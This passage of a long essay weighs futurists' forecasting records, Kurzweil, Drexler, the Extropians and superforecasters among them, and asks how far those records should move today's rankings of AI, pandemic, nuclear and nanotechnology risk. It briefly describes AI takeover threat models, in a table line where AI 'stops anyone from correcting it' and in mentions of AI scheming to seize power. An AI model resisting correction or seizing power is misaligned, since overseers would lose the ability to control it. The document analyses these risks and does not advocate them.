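The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to do the scoring instead. *Assessing Kurzweil* covered the predictions for 2009, which the volunteers split about evenly between right and wrong. Armstrong thought this was pretty good for ten-year predictions. The follow-up, *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), covered the predictions for 2019 from the same 1999 book. These did considerably worse, and more than half of the grades were "strongly wrong".

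Volunteers graded each of the 105 predictions for 2019 from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Someone who later reanalysed the grades, leaving out nine people who had skipped many questions, found that the number of true predictions depended heavily on how he combined them:

| Rule for calling a prediction true | Predictions that pass | Share of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade below 1.5 | 3 | 3% |
| Median grade of 1 | 6 | 6% |
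| Average grade below 2 | 8 | 8% |
| Most common grade is 1 | 14 | 13% |

Kurzweil does poorly under every rule in the table, but he has more than four times as many successes under the most generous rule as under the strictest.

One of these predictions was that cochlear implants, electronic devices that help deaf people hear, would be very effective and widely used by 2019. Volunteers most often graded this prediction 1, but many gave it a 4 or 5, so the average was about 2.5. By the end of 2019, surgeons had implanted roughly 740,000 of the devices worldwide. The WHO estimated at the time that 466 million people had disabling hearing loss, so there was about one implant for every 630 of them.

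On a strict reading the prediction was false, because one in 630 is not wide use. But most people with hearing loss don't need an implant, and in rich countries the operation had become a normal treatment for profound deafness, so a looser scorer would call the prediction true. Kurzweil did not say what he meant by "widely used", and the looser reading seems fairer to me only if he meant used by those who need it.

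Misunderstandings also tend to count against a forecaster. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that when a reader misunderstands a prediction, the misread version is usually false, because most claims about the future are. That may explain part of the gap between Kurzweil's scores and everyone else's, but it can't explain a gap as large as the one between 13% and 94%.

His lifespan forecasts failed for a clearer reason. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would add more than a year every year. Luu found that the true gain at the time was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029.

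He had reasoned that medicine was becoming an information technology and would improve as fast as computers. The Kurzweil Library's *How My Predictions Are Faring* describes the human genome project as "perfectly exponential", with the cost of reading DNA halving every year. Reading DNA did become vastly cheaper, but reading people's genes does not by itself make them live longer.

### Seven forecasts from 1995

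The early futurists also had their own forecasting contest. In 1995 the Extropians' magazine printed "Future Forecasts", in which seven people estimated when various technologies would arrive. Reboil lists them as Drexler, Max More, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, the cryonics executive Stephen Bridge, the computer scientists Mark Miller and Nick Szabo, and the futurist FM-2030. FM-2030, who died in 2000, had taken his name from the year in which he hoped to celebrate his hundredth birthday.

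*A Double Feature on The Extropians* (Tabarrok, 2023) introduced a retrospective on their answers. The questions included when people would have indefinite biological lifespans and when there would be "reproducing asteroid eaters", machines that mine asteroids and copy themselves.

Drexler reportedly came last of the seven. He is said to have expected that by 2026 there would be full molecular assemblers, uploaded minds, a large economy in space and a way to revive people frozen after death. With less than a month of 2026 left, none of these exists.

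His 1995 forecast for reviving frozen patients was near the early end of the range he had given in his 1986 book. He had stated his uncertainty clearly in the book, but it largely disappeared when a magazine asked him for a single date.

One of Drexler's admirers has asked how people would judge his forecasts if everything on the list arrived in the next 30 years, making him wrong by only a factor of two. That would be a respectable result for such strange technologies. Drexler's critic replied that he strongly doubted more than one of them would arrive by then.

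The contest is a fairer comparison than most, because all seven entrants answered the same questions in the same year. But they belonged to the same circles, so the contest shows only that Drexler was too optimistic even compared with other optimists. It is also only one contest, and its questions were related. Assemblers would have made most of the other items much easier, so a single mistake about assemblers could have made nearly all his answers wrong.

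### Trained forecasters and experts

Superforecasters are people who have done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on questions about politics and economics that resolved within a year or two. They are a harder standard to beat than futurists, who are an easy one.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 89 superforecasters and 80 experts together for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months they estimated the chance of various disasters, first alone and then in teams, and tried, mostly without success, to change one another's minds. The table compares their median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 with those from the 2008 Oxford conference. The tournament counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction.

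| Cause of extinction | Oxford conference, 2008 | Experts, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 19% | 6% | 1% |
| AI | 5% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.55% | 0.07% |

The Oxford participants' risk estimates were 19 times as high as the superforecasters' overall, and 200 times as high for engineered disease. They were much closer to the experts' estimates. Nobody can yet say which group was right. People who choose to study a danger may be unusually worried about it to begin with.

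The tournament also included questions about the near future, which the institute checked in September 2025. The superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, an AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The median superforecaster had expected this in 2035 and the median expert in 2030.

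Superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance to a gold medal by 2025, and experts 8.6%. Across four questions about AI progress, superforecasters gave an average chance of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. But both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, expecting clean hydrogen to become cheap sooner than it did.

The institute found no clear link between accuracy on the short-term questions and concern about the long-term risks, so these results don't show whose extinction estimates to trust. Someone who is good at predicting test scores may have no special insight into whether a machine would kill anyone.

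The pattern continued in 18 months of forecasts that the writer Benjamin Todd scored in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

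Todd, who was more bullish than most, made the same error. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. By September, models had reached 94%.

Other reviews found too much optimism about AI, including *2025 in AI predictions*, which concluded that most of the predictions it checked about 2025 had overestimated progress. It sampled notable public statements, which may overrepresent people who expected fast progress, because those who expect little to happen seldom announce it. Todd's period also ran well into 2026, so a forecaster could have overestimated progress in 2025 and underestimated it the following year.

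Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better on the questions about 2025, but the difference could easily have been chance. The date a person gave for human-level AI was therefore a poor guide to how well they would predict the next year.

The best recent AI forecast by an individual did about as well as Asimov. In 2021 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an imagined history of the next five years. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 of his predictions for 2022 to 2024 and found 19 totally correct, or 54%. The share fell from seven out of nine for 2022 to seven out of 16 for 2024. Asimov was sometimes predicting 50 years ahead, but Kokotajlo's field was changing much faster.

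### How large were the errors?

One way to compare mistakes in opposite directions is to divide the longer wait by the shorter one. A forecaster who expects something in ten years is wrong by a factor of two if it takes either five years or 20.

| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, around 2000: nanotechnology by 2010 | 10 years | More than 26 years | At least 2.6 times too soon |
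| Yudkowsky, 2001: AI that surpasses people, probably by 2010 | 9 years | More than 25 years | At least 2.8 times too soon |
| Experts, 2022: mathematics gold medal in 2030 | 8 years | 3 years | 2.7 times too late |
| Superforecasters, 2022: mathematics gold medal in 2035 | 13 years | 3 years | 4.3 times too late |

On this measure, the superforecasters' error about the medal was larger than either of Yudkowsky's errors so far. But unlike theirs, his errors grow every year until the technologies arrive. If assemblers take another century, his forecast for them will have been off by a factor of more than 12.

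The comparison also makes Yudkowsky look better than he should, because his two forecasts were central to his work, while the superforecasters answered many questions. Anyone who gives a 2.3% chance to each of 43 events should expect about one of them to happen. Yudkowsky also seldom gave probabilities that could be scored, so there is no way to tell whether his better guesses would have made up for the bad ones.

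Arb extracted and scored all of Asimov's predictions, but no one has done the same for the Extropians' messages, so the network's hit rate is unknown. Its nanotechnology forecasts that gave dates look worse than Asimov's record, while Bostrom's forecasts about supercomputers look better.

The early futurists made an ordinary kind of mistake. *Futurism's Track Record*, an informal survey of old predictions, gives the impression that futurists have usually been much better than respectable opinion at judging what would become feasible, but too optimistic about dates. It also found that almost nobody could predict which form a technology would take or how it would affect society. The early futurists' record on AI closely fits this pattern.

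Experts outside the network have had similar trouble. RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) reviews a 1964 survey of 82 authorities in various fields. The experts correctly predicted artificial organs and oral contraceptives, but they also considered the control of gravity.

Enthusiasm for a technology did not always make forecasts worse. The leaders of AI companies had strong commercial reasons to exaggerate, yet Todd's review found their forecasts only slightly off. Drexler was at least as enthusiastic about assemblers, and his forecasts ranked last among seven people who shared his hopes. The company leaders could see their own unreleased models and decide how much to spend on the next ones, while Drexler had no working assembler to measure and no budget to build one.

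## How much should this record change today's ranking of risks?

The record is a good reason to discount confident dates and forecasts that extinction is nearly certain, but it barely changes the order of the dangers. Recent rankings of extinction risk mostly put AI first, followed by engineered disease and nuclear war, with nanotechnology close to the bottom. Lowering AI to the level of the others would require a much larger discount than a few old forecasts can justify.

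### How the rankings moved after 2008

Nanotechnology fell in the rankings gradually. Sandberg (2014), in *From human extinction to super intelligence, two futurists explain*, called nuclear war the biggest direct threat and expected the danger from biotechnology to grow as DNA synthesis got cheaper. He thought nanotechnology and AI might become very risky later. By 2014, his concerns about nanotechnology were "smart poisons" and very fast arms races rather than grey goo.

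Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked with Bostrom and Sandberg at the Future of Humanity Institute, put AI first in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He estimated the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within a century. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) gives his figures as 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics and 1 in 6 overall. He gave nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each. He did not estimate nanotechnology separately, but included it in a combined 1 in 50 with dystopias, aliens, microbes from other planets and radical scientific experiments.

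Ord wrote that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* calls even that range surprisingly precise. It also points out that "unaligned AI" could mean only an AI that seizes power, or could also include one that makes a catastrophic mistake while trying to obey, or one that faithfully serves a tyrant. If Ord meant only an AI that seizes power, his total for AI should have been higher than 1 in 10.

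About four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine and a likely new arms race, and that climate risk had fallen because the most extreme warming now looked less likely. He also thought the classic story of an AI that schemes to seize power no longer applied directly, since language models are not inherently agents. But he expected people to turn them into powerful agents, which they had done by December 2026.

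Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where volunteers estimate probabilities, think nanotechnology is unlikely to cause a global catastrophe. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2022) records their figures for June 2022, when they thought AI was about five times as likely to cause near-extinction as all other dangers combined. In November 2025, forecasters in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) estimated that if a global catastrophe occurred, it had a 28% chance of coming from AI and a 2% chance of coming from nanotechnology. But they thought a nanotechnology catastrophe would be unusually deadly, with a 48% chance of killing at least 95% of humanity, compared with 8% for a biological one.

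80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, ranks problems by how much good one more person could do by working on them. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) added AI-enabled power grabs near the top and merged nuclear weapons into great power conflict. For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, more than 1,300 leaders and experts rated 33 risks by the harm they might do to the world's economy, population or natural resources. They ranked AI 30th over the next two years but fifth over the next ten, the largest rise of any risk. Extreme weather ranked first over ten years.

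The rows below measure different things, so only the order within each row means much.

| Ranking | AI | Engineered disease | Nuclear war | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008: extinction by 2100 | 5% | 2% | 1% | 5% for weapons, 0.5% for accidents |
| Ord's estimates, 2020: existential catastrophe within a century | 10% | 3% | 0.1% | Part of a 2% group |
| Metaculus forecasters, June 2022: near-extinction by 2100 | 1.56% | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
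| 80,000 Hours, 2026: priority for new workers | 1st and 2nd | 3rd | Part of 4th | Not listed |
| World Economic Forum, 2026: severity over ten years | 5th | Outside the top ten | Outside the top ten | No entry of its own |

AI's rank also depends on how fast it improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports experts' estimates, made in May and June 2026, of the risk of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave an AI catastrophe a 2% chance by 2100, and attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI, if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. Those figures rise to 10% and 67% if AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030.

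Risk estimates also depend on who is surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience at a Harvard event with AI researchers whom another team had surveyed in 2023. The researchers gave extinction or permanent disempowerment a median chance of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The Harvard audience's mean was 50.5% before the event. Because these people chose to attend a discussion of extinction, their estimates are a poor guide to what other people think.

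Experts who agree that AI is dangerous still disagree about which dangers matter most. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose from a list of 24 AI risks the three that worried them most over the next five years. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by only 26.8% of them, and 23.5% picked the centralisation of power. "AI" comes first in many rankings partly because it covers so many different risks.

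### The case that AI is the new nanotechnology

The similarities between the two alarms are hard to dismiss. Yudkowsky and Bostrom raised both, and some of their colleagues and readers helped spread them. Yudkowsky was unusually confident about both. The two scenarios also unfold in nearly the same way.

| Part of the story | Nanotechnology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway growth | Assemblers build more assemblers | AI designs better AI |
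| No time to react | The machines double every 17 minutes | AI goes from human level to far beyond it in weeks |
| One winner | A country that starts an hour late loses | The first superintelligence decides the future |
| Weak defences | A weapon is easier to build than a shield | A powerful AI is easier to build than a safe one |
| No second chance | Goo consumes the biosphere | The AI stops anyone from correcting it |

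Intelligent people spent years debating the later steps of the nanotechnology scenario, down to the size of the holes in the defenders' nets, although nobody could build the machine that the first step required. A sceptic can argue that the same is happening again with AI, because nobody has built an AI that improves itself without human help, and everything else in the right-hand column depends on one.

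The success of language models doesn't necessarily refute this objection. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, an essay by a nanotechnology graduate, compares ChatGPT with the IBM logo that researchers spelled out in xenon atoms. The logo was a real achievement and seemed to confirm that tiny machines would soon build things atom by atom. But the nanotechnology that succeeded relied mostly on chemistry, in products such as better screens and the fatty particles in vaccines. AI might likewise remain very useful without leading to the expected superintelligence.

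The danger at the top of a list may also be there because its probability was overestimated. Suppose ten dangers each have a true probability of 1%, and each estimate is equally likely to be three times too low, correct or three times too high. The chance that at least one danger gets an estimate of 3% is 1 − (2/3)^10, or about 98%. That danger will go to the top even though it is no more likely than the rest. An error like this may have raised the ranking of nanotech weapons in 2008, and one may be raising the ranking of AI now. Taking the median of many people's estimates helps only if they don't all make the same mistake.

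*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of extinction from AI should not guide governments at all. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that an estimate based on the deaths AI has caused so far would probably put the risk of extinction very low, but people are worried about future AI rather than current AI. Such uncertainty is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but a weaker reason to ignore the danger, because an unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high.

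### What assemblers never had

The best objection to comparing AI with molecular assemblers is that AI exists. People now test AI systems, measure their improvement from year to year and see them fail. Nobody could do this with assemblers in 2000, because none existed.

AI also attracts far more money than nanotechnology. The essay on nanotechnology estimates that the American government has spent about $45 billion on its national nanotechnology programme since 2001, very little of it on assemblers, and that investors have bet at least ten times as much on AI. That money pays for many attempts at each problem, and much of it comes from companies that already have paying customers. But it doesn't prove that AI will become superintelligent. In 2002 an American government agency reportedly expected the nanotechnology market to exceed $1 trillion by 2015, but such forecasts didn't bring assemblers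 any closer.

The reply therefore answers part of the comparison with nanotechnology. Most alarms about a future technology can fail simply because the technology doesn't arrive, but general AI has arrived. The claims about runaway growth, a single winner and the failure of every defence are still untested. We can't tell from the nanotechnology record whether the network was good at judging such claims, because the predicted technology never arrived to test them.

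Some sceptics accept that AI is powerful but expect it to change the world slowly. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. Both transformed society, but people took decades to reorganise their work around electricity. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warned readers not to adopt this view merely because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them. Their argument is mainly about how quickly people and institutions can change, so one model's performance neither confirms nor refutes it.

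Programming is a good test because AI has advanced so far there. In September 2026 Narayanan observed that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He expects AI to take over any task that someone can specify clearly, leaving people with the hard-to-define work between tasks. People would then limit the speed of the whole process and have chances to notice when something was going wrong.

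In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) said his view holds unless the trend breaks, for example because AI starts to improve itself. Yudkowsky has been predicting such self-improvement since the 1990s. They therefore disagree less about current AI than about whether building the next one will still require people.

Slow adoption gives workers and governments time to adjust, but it protects much less against a terrorist attack using a capable model or an accident inside an AI company, because either could happen before the rest of the economy has adopted AI.

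*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates the direction of AI forecasts from their speed and scale. The early futurists' record on AI supports this distinction, because they predicted direction much better than dates.

### What one miss and one hit can teach

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much a track record should change someone's mind. Suppose the network's alarms are either informative, meaning half of them come true, or weak, meaning one in ten does. Someone who has no idea which is correct gives each possibility a 50% chance.

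The nanotechnology alarm then fails. The chance of a failure was 50% if the alarms are informative and 90% if they are weak, so the probability that they are informative falls from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or about 36%.

If AI, the next case, counts as a hit, the probability rises to (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 74%. One success outweighs one failure because weak alarms seldom come true and even informative alarms often fail.

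| How AI counts | Chance that the alarms are informative | Chance that a new alarm comes true |
|---|---|---|
| As a hit | 74% | 39% |
| As unsettled | 36% | 24% |
| As a miss | 24% | 19% |

The result depends almost entirely on how we count AI. The technology arrived, but the catastrophe that people warned about has not happened. Because the warnings were about harm, the fairest choice is to count AI as "unsettled", which leaves the probability at 36%.

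AI's arrival should still count as some evidence that the alarm was informative. Suppose a technology had a 60% chance of arriving by now if an informative alarm named it, and a 40% chance if a weak one did. AI's arrival would then raise the probability that the alarm was informative from 36% to about 45%. Counting nanotechnology as a complete miss is also a little harsh, since the last of Drexler's original dates is still ten years away.

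The calculation treats the two alarms as independent, but the same people raised both and used similar arguments. Together, a miss and a hit favour "informative" by 0.25 to 0.09, or about 2.8 to 1. If the two linked cases provide only as much evidence as one independent case, a rough correction is to take the square root of that ratio, which is about 1.7 to 1. Even the generous reading then gives a probability of 62.5% instead of 74%. The starting figures are also invented. Someone who began with a 10% chance that the alarms were informative would reach only 24% after a miss and a full hit.

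The chance that a new alarm comes true differs by a factor of two between the best and worst rows of the table. Halving Ord's estimate for AI would reduce it from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20, still higher than his 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. The 1 in 10 would have to fall by a factor of 100 to match his estimate for nuclear war. The discount should probably apply to his estimate for engineered pandemics as well, because it came from the same circle of people. Even the superforecasters of 2022, who were much less worried than Ord, ranked AI above both engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

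A forecaster's track record matters most when there is little other evidence, as with nanotechnology in 2000. People can now study real AI systems, including the ways they misbehave, so the track records of those who first warned about them should count for less.

### Rules for making a ranking

A ranking is easier to correct if it gives each danger a date and some early signs. Someone who expected assemblers by 2010 could have written in 2000 that a laboratory should be placing carbon atoms mechanically by 2005. No laboratory was doing so by then, so readers could have moved nanotechnology down the list five years before the main forecast failed. The recent experiments with carbon on silicon would now be a reason to reconsider its rank.

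The Forecasting Research Institute has collected forecasts of this kind for AI. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The experts thought that if such an event happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would come by 2031. But even a precise question can leave out something important. In June 2026 the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count under the institute's question about governments restricting a release, because Anthropic had already released the models.

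Early signs are an imperfect guide to risk. The mousepox experiment has not led to any known attack, and grey goo might have become visible only hours before it caused a catastrophe.

A ranking by likelihood is also different from a list of where to spend money. Elga et al. (2025) studied how people divide a budget between several possible disasters. The chance of surviving all of them is the product of (sᵢ + aᵢvᵢ) over every disaster, where sᵢ is the chance of surviving disaster *i* with no spending on it, aᵢ is the increase in that chance if the whole budget went to it, and vᵢ is the share of the budget it receives.

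For example, suppose one disaster has a 20% chance and the whole budget would reduce it to 19%. Another has a 5% chance, which the same money would reduce to 1%. Spending everything on the likelier disaster gives a 77% chance of avoiding both (0.81 × 0.95), while spending it on the less likely one gives 79% (0.80 × 0.99).

Around 2000, even someone who ranked nanotechnology as the greatest danger would have done much better to spend money on vaccines than on defences against nanotechnology, because nobody knew what those defences would have to stop. An extra dollar can do more good in a neglected field, and 80,000 Hours' *Our list of the most pressing world problems* estimates that work on engineered pandemics gets only $1 billion to $2 billion a year, about 1/500 of what climate change gets. But neglect is not evidence that a danger is real. Most scientists neglected grey goo, for example,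 because they didn't believe in it.

Measures that help under several rankings are safer still. Some respondents to the 2008 Oxford survey wanted governments to prepare for categories of disaster rather than individual types. Ord describes two newer examples. One is genetic sequencing that reads all the DNA and RNA in a sample, so it can detect a previously unknown virus. The other is cleaning indoor air with filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light. Both would work against natural and engineered diseases, and cleaner air would also prevent colds and flu. By contrast, a worldwide shield against assemblers would have had no use by 2026.

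People should be especially careful about actions they can't undo if technologies arrive in a different order than expected. Yudkowsky's race to build AI before nanotechnology was a bet of this kind. 80,000 Hours has made what it calls a "significant bet" on AI, and since April 2025 it has not actively investigated problems unrelated to AI's effects. That decision is fairly easy to reverse, because the charity can resume investigating them.

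The MacArthur Foundation used to provide about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction. According to Ord, when it withdrew, experts had to leave for other careers just as the danger was rising. A new donor could replace the money in a year, but replacing the experts might take a decade.

Some effort should go to dangers that nobody has listed. Ord gave unforeseen dangers from human activity a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the same as engineered pandemics. The futurists' early lists left out mirror bacteria, which biologists now take seriously. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) expects scientists to discover many more such risks in the coming decades. He points out that the atomic bomb would once have seemed absurd, since it involves bringing together two pieces of metal that a person could carry.

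Nobody can build a defence against an unknown danger, but people can fund general work, such as looking for hazards before an experiment begins or improving how institutions make decisions. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* suggested that 80,000 Hours should put more emphasis on such broad work. In 2025 the charity instead removed this work from its main list because methods are hard to rank against problems, though it still considers the work very important. The change makes the list clearer, but readers may now overlook the work.

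Someone should keep checking the dangers that have fallen down the list. Nuclear war seemed an almost forgotten danger when Ord was writing his book, but within a few years he thought the risk had risen. Nanotechnology now gets very little attention. 80,000 Hours' *Topic archive* has two items on atomically precise manufacturing and 252 on the most pressing problems.

Nielsen still thinks it plausible that grey goo could be made easily, and argues that something similar happened twice on Earth, when life began and when microbes filled the air with oxygen. Both took many millions of years, so they are weak evidence that grey goo could take over in days. Still, a review of nanotechnology every year or two would need only a few specialists, who could look for a machine that recharges its own tools or one that builds a thousand-atom structure without anyone correcting its mistakes. Either would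 be a good reason to rank nanotechnology higher again.
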